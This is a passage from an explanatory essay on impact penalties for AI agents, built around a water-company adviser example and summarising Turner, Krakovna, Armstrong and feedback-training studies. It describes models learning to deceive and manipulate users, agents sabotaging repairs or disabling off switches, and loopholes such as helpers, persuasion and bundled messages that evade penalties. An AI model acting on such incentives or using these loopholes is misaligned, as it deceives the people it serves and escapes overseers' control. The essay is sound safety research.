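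If the company finds a way to bar the campaign, the plain message and the discouraging message tie, even though only the plain one gets the pipe repaired. This is still an improvement on counting reactions, which put the discouraging message 1.35 points ahead. The company could now break the tie with a bonus of 0.01 points for a completed repair. As before, a bonus would encourage the agent to overstate the case for digging, and the penalty does nothing to discourage that.

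The campaign wins only because the score also covers later questions. If the company scored only this answer, the campaigning message would get 1 point and tie with the other two. The reason to influence people therefore comes from the score, and leaving reactions out only removes the penalty for doing so. This matters whenever the agent's score depends on what people do next, as many practical scores do, including sales and user ratings.

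### Models trained on people's responses

Researchers have trained language models by rewarding them for how audiences respond, mostly using other language models as the audience. These experiments are relevant to cases like the campaigning message, where the score already gives the agent a reason to influence people and no penalty opposes it. They don't test Turner's formula, because the models had no impact penalty, and a penalty that leaves responses out doesn't reward anything, whereas this training rewarded the responses.

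In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to get good ratings from simulated users. In each round, the users rated their conversations with the model. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

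| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Not admitting that a booking had failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user going ahead and enjoying it at first | To leave out the bad consequences |
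| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well in most of these settings, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

The advice setting is closest to the leak example, because the model's later ratings depended on what users did outside the conversation. By leaving out the drawbacks, the model greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, since it assumes that users who do something harmful are pleased with the result. They argue that a model could still learn to find the minority who are pleased, at least in the short term.

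They tested that idea in the therapy setting by making only some users easy to exploit, with background information implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A water company that checked a sample of its agent's messages could miss this kind of manipulation if the agent tried it only on the one manager likely to approve a campaign.

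In one attempt to prevent the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. It might ask, for example, whether someone really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This resembles the discouraging message, though here the incentive came from the ratings and not from a penalty on what users did. In the therapy setting, mixing in conversations from safety training helped little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data.

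El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, added competition between messages. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between two messages on the same subject, and training made the models more likely to produce the message the majority chose. In one version, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table shows the percentage of messages that another language model judged to have each problem, before and after this version of the training.

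| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

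Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The changes are much smaller than those Williams and colleagues found. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts, but the increase was from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48.

Success with the audience is also less closely tied to misleading it than the overall pattern suggests. Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated audience while the disinformation in them fell by more than a quarter. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, winning only about half a percentage point more often than an even split. Rewarding a model for people's responses seems to make deception more likely, but the model may also find honest ways to appeal to an audience.

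Both experiments used a simulated audience during training, so the influence might not work on people. El and Zou tested this for Llama's sales pitches by showing people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained model and one from the original, and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its success rate with the simulated audience. The trained model had therefore learned something that appeals to real people, though the test doesn't show whether the misleading pitches were the ones that worked.

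*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies influence on people in more realistic conditions. Its experiments in the US, the UK and India covered public policy, finance and health, and some of the participants' decisions had real stakes. It measures a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics separately from its success in changing what people believe and do. This distinction matters for a penalty that leaves out people's reactions, because a designer could still directly penalize manipulative wording, which is part of the agent's own output. But an agent can also cause large changes with an accurate message that contains no manipulation.

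The training experiments don't test influence that takes months to produce a reward, as the campaign for sensors would. El and Zou rewarded single messages, and Williams and colleagues mostly used conversations of one or two steps. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce much more harm than the short conversations did. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve.

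## When a reaction is counted: before the agent acts or after

The tables so far assume that each message is the agent's only action. But a repair takes weeks to arrange, and the agent can send more messages in the meantime. Whether it has a reason to interfere depends on when the penalty compares the world with the baseline. "Counting reactions" can therefore mean either of two rules, which give the agent different incentives.

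### The leak example in three steps

Suppose the agent sends the plain message at step 1. At step 2, the company's engineers book a crew and prepare to close the road. At step 3, the agent can let them go ahead or stop them with a second message, such as a false warning that a gas main runs beside the pipe. The company has already scored the first message, so the agent keeps its point either way. Each message causes 0.1 units of direct change, and the dig causes 10.

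The initial inaction baseline is a world in which the agent never sent anything and nobody dug. If the penalty compares the actual world with this baseline once, at the end, they differ by 10.1 units when the dig goes ahead. If the agent stops the dig, they differ by 0.2 units, because only the two messages remain.

Under the stepwise baseline with a rollout, the agent receives a penalty at step 1 for the predicted dig. The rollout simulates what happens if the agent does nothing further, so a plan to stop the dig later doesn't lower this penalty. By step 3, the dig will happen if the agent does nothing, so stopping it counts as a new change of 10 units and the agent receives a second penalty.

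Without a rollout, the comparison at step 1 extends only one step ahead, when the message has arrived but nobody has started digging. The agent is therefore penalized for the message but never for the digging. The table shows the results with μ at 0.15.

| Rule | Change counted if the dig goes ahead | Total (U) | Change counted if the agent stops it | Total (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction baseline | 10.1 | −0.515 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
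| Stepwise baseline with rollout | 10.1 | −0.515 | 20.2 | −2.03 |
| Stepwise baseline without rollout | 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.2 or more | 0.97 or less |

Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent's best plan is to give the correct location and then sabotage the repair. This plan scores even higher than the discouraging message, which gets 0.835. The stepwise baseline with a rollout removes the incentive to sabotage the repair, but the agent still won't send the plain message, because the discouraging one still gets 0.835.

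Without a rollout, the agent sends the campaigning message, as it did when the company deliberately left out people's reactions. A designer might skip rollouts only because long forecasts are unreliable or take too much computation, and would then unintentionally leave out most human reactions. Reactions that happen within a single step still count, so the length of a step also affects which reactions are counted.

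### Clinginess in advance and clinginess afterwards

Krakovna and Turner discussed this difference in the comments on Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). Turner worried about measuring which states of the world remain reachable while penalizing increases as well as decreases. When people do something new in response to an agent, they make some states more reachable. The agent would be penalized for that increase, so it would have an incentive to stop them. Turner thought this might be the strongest possible incentive for clinginess.

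Krakovna replied that the stepwise baseline was enough to deal with this. Once the agent has acted, people's reactions are part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by taking further steps to prevent them. It still has a reason to choose a first action that people will react to less. She suggested calling this initial incentive *ex ante* clinginess, and the incentive to interfere later *ex post* clinginess. She wasn't sure the first should count as clinginess, and considered it desirable overall because it also keeps an agent from achieving large effects through long chains of small causes.

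Turner agreed that it was a good property "as a reasonable person would execute it". He worried that an agent might constrain people's reactions in advance as tightly as it could. He thought preventing this would take a further rule, intent verification, which penalizes actions that don't serve the agent's goal. He also doubted the connection with scapegoating, which he thought could arise only if a measure explicitly assigns responsibility and treats some parts of the world as agents.

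Krakovna and Turner are each right about one of the messages. The agent avoids the campaigning message because it would lead people to do too much, which is the restraint Krakovna wanted. It prefers the discouraging message because it would lead people to do less, which is what worried Turner. The rollout at step 1 contains less digging in both cases, so the penalty can't distinguish restraint from obstruction.

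The agent can also obstruct the repair by sending two separate messages in the right order. Suppose it first warns the company against digging anywhere in the area. Nobody is planning to dig, so the warning changes almost nothing and counts as 0.1 units of impact. When the agent then sends the location, the company mostly doesn't dig, and this message counts as 1.1 units. The total is 1.2 units, which leaves the agent with 0.82 points.

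In the reverse order, the location counts as 10.1 units. The warning then reduces the change caused through people from 10 units to 1, which counts as another 9.1, and the agent finishes with −1.88 points. The stepwise baseline therefore penalizes the agent heavily for talking people out of a reaction they have already begun, and very little for doing so beforehand.

Turner's post calls the same tactic *ex ante* offsetting. An agent predicts that people will react strongly to a plan and acts beforehand to prevent the reaction. *Towards a New Impact Measure* also mentions concealment, in which the agent hides what it has done so that nobody reacts. An adviser can't hide its answer from the person who asked, but it could ask the engineer to keep the answer from the rest of the company.

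In the rescued-vase simulation from *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the stepwise baseline gave the agent no incentive to put the vase back. This supports Krakovna's claim about later interference, at least for objects. But nobody in the simulation reacts to the rescue, so the result isn't evidence about interference with people or attempts to prevent their reactions in advance.

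### Effects that arrive after the comparison

Krakovna had described the problem with leaving out rollouts a few months earlier, in a comment on Turner's game between a human and a machine. In her example, the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks a few steps later. By then the stepwise baseline includes the breakage, so the agent is penalized for it only if the penalty applies to putting the vase on the belt. She noted that the same problem applies to influence on people.

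A designer could close this gap by penalizing every vase placed on a belt. But in a vase factory, the belt may carry the vase to the next stage of production. Krakovna concluded that the designer would need accurate causal information about each task, which she called a big ask. A message in an engineer's inbox is like the vase on the belt. It does nothing by itself, and whether the company wants what follows depends on the message.

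Turner answered that his simulations run on indefinitely after each action, so the breakage would count exactly once. This solves the problem only for the all-knowing agent he assumed. Krakovna pointed out that a real agent would still not be penalized for effects that are hard to model, and would have an incentive to use those effects to reach its goals. People's reactions to advice are often hard to model, particularly when many people are involved.

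Real forecasts also cover a limited time. Turner's penalty covers a fixed period, which he suggested could be a hundred years, and he listed "impact shunting", or delaying an effect until the period is over, as one way to get around it. The limit matters much more if the period is short. If the water company's rollout covers four weeks and the city needs six to approve roadworks, the entire dig falls outside the forecast. The agent could then campaign for sensors with almost no penalty, as long as the city started laying them in the second month.

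The usual rollout also gives the wrong penalty for advice that comes in parts. Lindner and colleagues object that it assumes the agent will do nothing after the action being evaluated. If an adviser sends a location on Monday and the safety instructions on Tuesday, the rollout would penalize Monday's message for any accident the instructions would prevent. They suggest forecasting what the agent would actually do next.

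In the leak example, the suggestion would weaken the protection against sabotage. An agent that already planned to stop the dig would receive a penalty of only 0.2 units at step 1, because the forecast would include its second message and no digging. Stopping the dig at step 3 would add 10.1 units, for a total of 10.3. The penalty for letting the dig go ahead is 10.1. The difference between the two plans' penalties would shrink from 10.1 units to 0.2, so a small advantage from sabotage would be enough to make the agent choose it.

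### When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

The stepwise baseline stops an agent from undoing what it set in motion, which has been an advantage so far but can also lead to serious harm. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), which Krakovna wrote as Vika two years after the discussion with Turner, describes an agent that has to drive along a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps its speed if the agent does nothing, and it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian.

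As with the open front door, a rollout penalizes the agent for the predicted harm at the start, whether or not the agent later prevents it. Running the light then adds no further penalty, and stopping would probably add one. The initial inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to brake, because in that baseline the car never moved and the pedestrian is unharmed.

An adviser faces the same situation whenever someone misunderstands it. Suppose the engineers misread the location at step 2 and prepare to open the wrong street. A correction would prevent one dig and cause another, so under the stepwise baseline with a rollout, its penalty is about 20 units, or 3 points, which is more than the reward for any message. The agent therefore says nothing, and the crew digs in the wrong place. Under the initial inaction baseline, both digs are equally far from a world with no digging, so the penalty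 for the correction is only 0.015 points. This wouldn't deter the agent from correcting the engineers, although it would still prefer to cancel the work.

A correction is penalized heavily partly because the measure treats preventing an event like causing it. In the 2018 discussion, Krakovna noted that with such a measure, the worse a car crash would be, the more the agent is penalized for preventing it. With enough people standing at the roadside, the agent would let the car crash. Turner had suggested treating the whole journey as a single action, in which the agent starts a self-driving car and then does nothing. Krakovna replied that this amounts to the initial inaction baseline, and that the agent would again be penalized for people's reactions to the car throughout the journey. The same would happen if the water company treated a year of advice as one action.

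Krakovna's 2020 post attributes the difficulty to a conflict between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding incentives to undo them. Whether undoing an effect is good depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Saving the vase was the task, while opening the front door was only a means to it. In the leak example, the repair is part of the task but a panic about the city's water supply isn't, so it would be useful for an agent to calm the panic but not to cancel the repair.

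This distinction is missing from both baselines, so Krakovna returned to the initial inaction baseline and left the distinction to the reward. The designer gives the agent points in every state where the task remains done, such as every state with an intact vase. For the water company, this means a bonus for a repaired pipe. At a μ of 0.15, the bonus would have to exceed 1.485 points to make repair more attractive than sabotage, and it would bring back the incentive to exaggerate the case for digging.

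Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this remedy. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also lead the agent to ignore harmful side effects of the finished task. Some tasks, such as that of an adviser that earns points question by question, have no final state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Krakovna also proposed restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward, with a rollout at each restart. If the company scores the location immediately, the new baseline includes the coming dig, and stopping it counts as 10 units of impact, as under the stepwise baseline. But the company may want to wait until the crew has found the leak before awarding the point. In that case, the baseline contains no dig until the work is over, so at a μ of 0.15 the agent would give up its point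 to avoid a penalty of about 1.5.

Stuart Armstrong commented on the post that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. Before the agent answers, it avoids a 10-unit penalty if the dig never happens, but once it has answered, it receives a 10-unit penalty for preventing the same dig. An agent that can foresee this change has a reason to prevent the dig before it answers, as it does when it sends the warning first.

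### People also react to silence

In the leak example, the pipe keeps leaking if the agent sends nothing. A real company would do something about it, perhaps hire a surveyor with listening equipment, who would find the leak a few weeks later, and a crew would then dig in the same place. It might also restart the agent and ask again. A rollout that covers these weeks includes people's reactions to the agent sending nothing in the baseline, and this changes which message scores best.

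The next table again uses a μ of 0.15 and scores silence as 0 throughout. It leaves out the difference between digging now and digging a few weeks later, and assumes that the repair would be part of any larger campaign.

| What follows if the agent is silent | Change in the baseline | Plain | Discouraging | Campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe keeps leaking | 0 | −0.515 | 0.835 | −13.515 |
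| A surveyor finds the leak | 10 | 0.985 | −0.365 | −12.015 |
| The restarted agent campaigns for sensors | 100 | −12.515 | −13.865 | 1.485 |

If a surveyor would have found the leak anyway, the agent sends the message the company wants, because the repair also happens in the baseline and so doesn't count as the agent's impact. Talking the company out of the repair would count as a large change. This works only because the company could have found the leak without the agent, whose answer saves a few weeks and a surveyor's fee. When nobody else can answer the question, the baseline contains no repair, and the agent again prefers the message that discourages one.

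The last row is more troubling because the agent ends up doing whatever it expects its restarted self to do. If it expects its restarted self to campaign, then campaigning immediately gets almost no penalty, and the plain message gets a huge one for departing from the expected campaign. If it expects its restarted self to send the plain message, the totals are those in the second row and the agent chooses the plain message. The baseline can't rule out the bad case because, as Krakovna explained to a commenter on her 2020 post, it describes what happens by default, not what should happen.

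Turner noticed the circularity in 2018. He expected that if an AI did nothing, its makers would adjust the design and start it again, though he wrote that people tend to imagine everyone forgetting about AI instead. The adjusted agent would also simulate what happens if it does nothing, and Turner asked where this would end. He guessed that people would eventually try a completely different kind of agent. His own turn-by-turn formula seemed to him to avoid the problem, and one reason is that the people in its simulations stop acting when the machine does, so nobody rebuilds it.

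Armstrong and Levinstein mention the same difficulty in a footnote. Their baseline depends on a rare accident that blocks the start signal. The less likely the accident, the more it will surprise people, who will question their estimates and probably try to switch the AI on again. They point to separate proposals for handling people's suspicion and for making the AI disregard later attempts to start it, but don't work out either one in the footnote.

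The initial inaction baseline is a world in which the agent was switched on but stayed silent from the first day. After six months of useful answers, the company's agent would still be comparing its next message with that world. The company would probably have replaced a silent agent long ago, so the agent has to forecast what its replacement would have said and how people would have reacted.

The stepwise baseline raises a different question because it involves a working adviser suddenly falling silent. One commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* wanted the comparison to leave out the "confused programmers" who would wonder why the agent had turned itself off. Their confusion is part of the baseline at every step if the comparison uses a rollout; otherwise it is left out, along with every other slow reaction.

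Keeping people's planned responses in the baseline can also make an agent safer. Another commenter described an agent that could seize control but that people are about to confine, and asked whether it would be penalized more for seizing control or for letting itself be confined. Turner replied that the penalty would be larger for seizing control, because the agent would be confined if it did nothing. If the baseline left out everything people would do, the agent could prevent its confinement without being penalized for doing so.

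The water company would therefore want a baseline that includes the surveyor and any plans to shut the agent down, but excludes further runs of the same agent. Disregarding later attempts to start the AI, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, would exclude those runs. It wouldn't exclude a replacement with a similar design, which might reason the same way and recommend the same campaign.

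## Penalising changes in ability instead of effects on the world

Every rule so far measures impact as a change in the world. Turner's game between a human and a machine had left him choosing between an agent that restrains people and one that uses them. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the username TurnTrout, he wrote that this dilemma comes from thinking about "effects on the world". Anyone who adds up effects has to decide whose they are, and the dilemma follows from that decision.

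Turner proposed measuring how an action changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. An agent that paints one car pink can still do almost anything else, but if it covers the universe with pink cars, it has no resources left for anything else. He called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP, because the agent keeps its attainable utility for many goals close to what it would have been if it had done nothing.

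### The penalty

The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, R₁ to Rₙ, each of which is a way of scoring what happens. They don't have to include anything the designer wants. For each goal, Q(s, a) is the attainable utility: the score the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. In the notation Turner and colleagues used in *Conservative Agency*, which is simpler than that of the 2018 post, the penalty is

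PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the null action. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the score for the task, and λ weights the penalty, as μ does in the earlier formula. SCALE is usually the sum of the attainable utilities after the null action, so the result doesn't depend on whether the designer scores goals in ones or thousands. With this scale, an action that destroys every ability incurs a penalty of exactly λ. In most of the paper's simulations, reaching the target ended the episode, so the agent could do nothing afterwards. It therefore got 1 − λ for finishing, and it never finished when λ was above 1.

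The vertical bars make the penalty count gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that people are about to switch off would gain ability by disabling the switch. They compared several versions in five small grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The full version, which forecast events several steps ahead, got the best outcome in all five. A version that counted only losses disabled the off switch.

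Krakovna thought that penalising gains might also make an agent settle for worse solutions than safety requires. The penalty is the same whether the switch in such a simulation stands for a supervisor's command, which the agent should obey, or an obstacle, which it should remove.

### No one has to assign blame

The formula compares two forecasts of the agent's own abilities. It doesn't matter whether the wind, a repair crew or another program changed an ability. AUP still needs good forecasts but, unlike Turner's earlier formula, it doesn't need to separate people's choices from the rest of the world.

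Turner concluded that AUP gave the agent no incentive for scapegoating and little for clinginess. A crew digging up a road hardly affects what an adviser could achieve, so the adviser has little reason to prevent the digging. In the leak example, the company could get its pipe repaired without AUP penalising the agent for the repair. AUP might penalise the campaigning message more than the plain one, because sensors under every street would make the agent better at any auxiliary goal that depends on knowing about the city.

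People's reactions still count when they change the agent's own options, as when someone switches it off, restricts its access or gives it more computing power. In one of Turner's examples, the agent expects a 95% chance that a person will switch it off. It has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if it stays on and 0 if it doesn't. Disabling the switch would raise all three from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, so the average change is 0.95. Turner divided this by 0.5, the assumed impact of a small reference action, and got a penalty of 1.9, all of which comes from the decision the agent expects the person to make. No plan could earn more than 1 point, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

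### A case with two goals

Suppose the water company's agent has two auxiliary goals, each worth 0.5 while the agent stays on and nothing once it is off. If it sends no message, there is a 1% chance that the company switches it off. The plain answer raises the chance to 3%, perhaps because the roadworks annoy people and the managers reconsider the project. A third message persuades the company to demolish a disused waterworks. Nobody minds enough to switch off the agent, and neither goal involves the building.

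| Message | Chance of being switched off | Attainable utility per goal | Total penalty before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.495 | 0 |
| Plain answer | 3% | 0.485 | 0.02 |
| Argument for demolition | 1% | 0.495 | 0 |

The plain answer lowers each goal's attainable utility by 0.01, for a total penalty of 0.02. The demolition receives no penalty, although it is the only one of these outcomes that removes a building. A flattering message that reduced the chance of being switched off from 1% to zero would receive a penalty of 0.01, half that of the plain answer.

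The gap arises because AUP measures the agent's abilities. Turner considered measuring what people could achieve, but found that complicated and used the agent's abilities as a stand-in. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to preserve care for others, draws the same distinction between AUP, which protects the agent's own options, and the paper's rule, which limits harm to the people the agent affects. The stand-in works best when people and the agent need the same things. A factory robot and the workers both need a clear floor, but an adviser that only writes text doesn't need the waterworks that people rely on.

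A theorem by Turner seems to rule out actions that incur no penalty. It states that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve at least one other goal. This covers the demolition only if it changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, and even then the agent is penalised only if the other goal is on the designer's list. A commenter on the post found Turner's proof unclear and pointed out an easier one, but that proof uses a goal constructed for the purpose, which a practical list is unlikely to contain.

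The company could add a third goal, keeping the old waterworks standing, also worth 0.5 while the agent stays on. The penalty would then be 0.495 for the demolition and 0.03 for the plain answer. But someone would have to think of the waterworks beforehand, and AUP was supposed to spare the designer from listing things to protect. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in their simulations. Those goals assigned a score to every possible state of a tiny world, so almost anything the agent moved would affect some of them. A random goal for an adviser might depend only on what the adviser observes, which may include nothing further about the waterworks.

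### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments on TurnTrout's post that an AUP agent could do anything useful. The 2018 version measures each penalty in units of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and gives the agent a budget of N units. Shah imagined a case where people are used to the reference action, but every other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. The agent then can't take any other action.

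The two-goal case shows how this could happen. Suppose making a paperclip changes the two attainable utilities by 0.001 in total. The plain answer's penalty is then 0.02 divided by 0.001N, or 20/N points. If the answer earns 1 point, the agent sends it only when N is above 20. The argument for demolition has no penalty at any N, so the agent sends it even at the smallest budget if it earns any points.

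Shah added that a penalty fixed at 1.01 for every action would meet all but one of the requirements Turner listed, because the agent would never act. He thought it hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent catastrophic plans and still leave the agent useful. Adding the waterworks to the list of goals makes the company's agent safer, but relies on a judgement about what people value. Raising N to allow the plain answer makes the agent more useful, but also permits every other plan with a penalty of that size.

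Turner had expected the agent to be sensitive to being switched off and saw this as mostly an advantage, since it would discourage actions people might disapprove of. People could also promise in advance not to switch the agent off before a set date unless it misbehaved. If the agent believed the promise, the plain answer would no longer raise its chance of being switched off from 1% to 3%. In a later update, Turner wrote that he had tentatively found a new form of the long-term penalty that would remove the "approval noise" altogether.

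But an agent that cares about approval also cares about what people find out. Turner himself expected such an agent to cause small, bad effects only if it was practically sure nobody would notice. Approval also gives no protection when the agent has persuaded people to want the result, as with the demolition.

To make the agent useful, Turner relied on starting with a small N and raising it until the agent did something worthwhile. *Conservative Agency* similarly suggests lowering λ until the agent becomes effective. Naiff and Goel share Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that this procedure could skip past the useful range. They also doubt that people would recognize when they had left the safe range, since the agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't.

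Shah said the wider disagreement followed a pattern. He would raise a strange case, and Turner would answer that another part of the design dealt with it, or that nobody had described a situation in which anything bad happened. Shah wanted an argument that covered all possible cases. Without one, he wouldn't be surprised if there were a harmful case nobody had thought of yet.

### Intent verification

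Turner relied heavily on intent verification, the extra check meant to stop an agent from gaming the penalty through concealment, delay or offsetting in advance. An agent could also build a device that fed it whatever observations an auxiliary goal required, so that its attainable utilities never appeared to change. Turner noticed that such tricks usually include a step that doesn't help with the task.

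The check compares the best task score the agent could reach after an action with the best it could reach after doing nothing. If the action doesn't raise that score, the agent loses 1.01 points, which is more than the whole task is worth. In the leak example, the check would block a false warning sent ahead of the location, because the warning earns no points.

The agent can get around this by putting the warning and the location in one message, which as a whole raises the score from 0 to 1. Turner saw that the check needs fine-grained actions. For larger actions, such as going to the store and buying food, he suggested allowing only what the agent would do if there were no penalty, and stopping when the plan's impact became too large. Without a penalty, the water company's agent would choose the campaigning message, so under this rule it could only send that message or say nothing.

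The company could instead check every sentence separately. The exaggerated warning would fail, but so would a true warning about a gas main, because the company scores only the location. The argument for laying sensors would pass because it adds half a point. Turner conceded that the check might be too strict, but he preferred that to a check that was too lax. He also left open whether some harmful behaviour could help with the task and still escape both the penalty and the check. The demolition would be such a behaviour whenever it raised the agent's score.

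These weaknesses matter because Turner needed the check to deal with *ex ante* clinginess, which the stepwise baseline doesn't remove. The formula in *Conservative Agency* doesn't include the check, so the paper's good results in grid worlds are no evidence that the check works.

### Building a helper or persuading a person

In 2018 Turner argued that creating a powerful successor would count as about the same impact as becoming that successor. A commenter gave a counterexample with three goals. The agent wants to achieve R, which is so complicated that the penalty hardly covers it. It also has to keep its ability to achieve A and avoid gaining ability to affect B. It therefore builds a powerful assistant that pursues R but would switch to A if asked. The agent's ability to achieve A and to affect B stays the same, while the assistant pursues R with far more power than the agent could have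 acquired openly.

Stuart Armstrong worked out the general problem in 2020. As Naiff and Goel summarize his result, an agent can use a helper to escape a penalty for gaining abilities, but not a penalty for losing them. The penalty for gaining abilities covers only what the agent itself could achieve, so extra power held by an independent helper doesn't count. The helper must be outside the agent's control when it starts to act, or its abilities would count as the agent's own. Naiff and Goel consider the restrictions on such a helper too loose to stop the agent from gaining power.

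This undermines the reason for counting gains, which was to stop the agent from acquiring power or resisting correction. It also weakens the penalty for losses. Naiff and Goel note that a powerful enough agent can take drastic actions and still be able to achieve its other goals, because it has so many ways to achieve them.

They also remark that the agent could convince a human to do what it wants instead of building a helper. This is easier for an agent that writes messages, because people already exist, have far more access to the world than a text channel provides, and are independent in the sense that Armstrong's loophole requires. The argument for demolition is an example, since the company does the work and the agent is no more capable than before.

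Penalising changes in ability also doesn't help if the agent is so persuasive that people's actions count as part of its own abilities. If the agent could persuade the company tomorrow, it can still attain the results of persuasion after doing nothing today. Using that influence may therefore change its attainable utilities very little, even if it changes the city a lot.

A measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, which uses billions of variables, doesn't have this loophole. Naiff and Goel point out that such a measure counts a change the same way whether the agent or a helper caused it. It would count the demolition in full, but it would also count the repair, so the agent would again have a reason to discourage the digging.

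Turner did not accept working out who is responsible as the remedy, and he still called it a red herring when he discussed the helper problem. He did change his mind about other things. In a later review of his 2018 post, he wrote that it had failed to communicate the key insights. He now focused on power-seeking and suggested penalizing an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal, which requires no list of auxiliary goals. This version would penalize a campaign that gave the agent better sensors, but not the demolition, because the agent gains no power from it.

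At the end of a series of posts, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side-effect problems across an extremely wide range of real tasks, for agents less capable than humans. He gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists. In October 2024 he wrote that the work on low impact had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He found the vase-breaking robot quaint, because a robot built on a language model would presumably have learned that nobody wants broken vases. He still thought AUP might help train agents to check with people before doing anything drastic, but added that asking the agents to check might be enough.

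### Ability penalties and language models

Few researchers have applied AUP to language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that work on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly tested their behaviour, for instance by simulating their tools so that risky actions have no consequences. Other systems block individual actions that are hard to reverse. Choudhury and colleagues did subtract points, but for failed software tests, which are effects on the world.

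The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is the closest experimental descendant of AUP. Attainable utilities are hard to compute for a language model, so the method replaces them with scores from other models acting as overseers. Each overseer scores a proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is still a sum of absolute differences, now between these scores. The method raises the penalty's weight after a bad outcome and lowers it gradually after acceptable ones, so the designer sets a tolerable rate of violations instead of guessing λ.

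The researchers tried this on text-based adventure games in which human annotators had labelled harm, deception and other ethical violations. In one game, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% without the penalty to 10.9% with a target of 10%. The average reward fell from 54 to 49. One overseer assessed people's autonomy and another assessed honesty, so the penalty could cover influence on others even when that influence left the agent's own options unchanged.

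An overseer might well object to a message that argues for demolishing a waterworks, if it could predict what readers would do. The method gains this advantage by giving up independence from human values, since someone has to tell the overseers what to look for. Like the original formula, it penalizes differences in either direction, so it penalizes an answer that the overseers consider more honest than the cautious alternative just as it does a less honest one. Because the method controls an average rate of violations, it isn't well suited to extremely rare disasters.

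*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is a theoretical study of an assistant that sends messages to a person. The assistant has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The impact penalty is a version of AUP for an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. For each auxiliary goal, it measures how much the expected score changes between the assistant's beliefs before it acts and its beliefs after it has acted and seen the person's reply, then averages these changes.

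The person's immediate reply therefore counts, but a reaction that takes weeks isn't included in that round's penalty. Because truthfulness ranks above low impact, the assistant can't reduce its penalty by sending a false warning. It could still argue for the demolition using only true statements, and the penalty would be zero if none of the auxiliary goals involved the building. Low impact also ranks above the task, with weights chosen so that usefulness can't make up for a significant penalty. Shah's worry about useless agents applies more strongly here than to a penalty the agent can trade against its score.

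Nayebi proves that an assistant with these priorities would defer, tell the truth and minimise its impact, and that small errors in learning the objectives would cause only a limited number of failures. For a real language model, Nayebi suggests measuring impact as a distance between the model's internal representations. According to the paper, this works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, but agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data.

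## Exempting the answer, or its intended consequences, from the penalty

The water company can't list every harm it wants to avoid, but it knows it wants the repair. Armstrong and Levinstein thought designers could usually describe the effect they wanted much better than the effects they feared. They therefore proposed penalizing an agent's effects in general and exempting the wanted one. The exemption has to cover the repair but not the campaign for sensors.

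### Exempting the message

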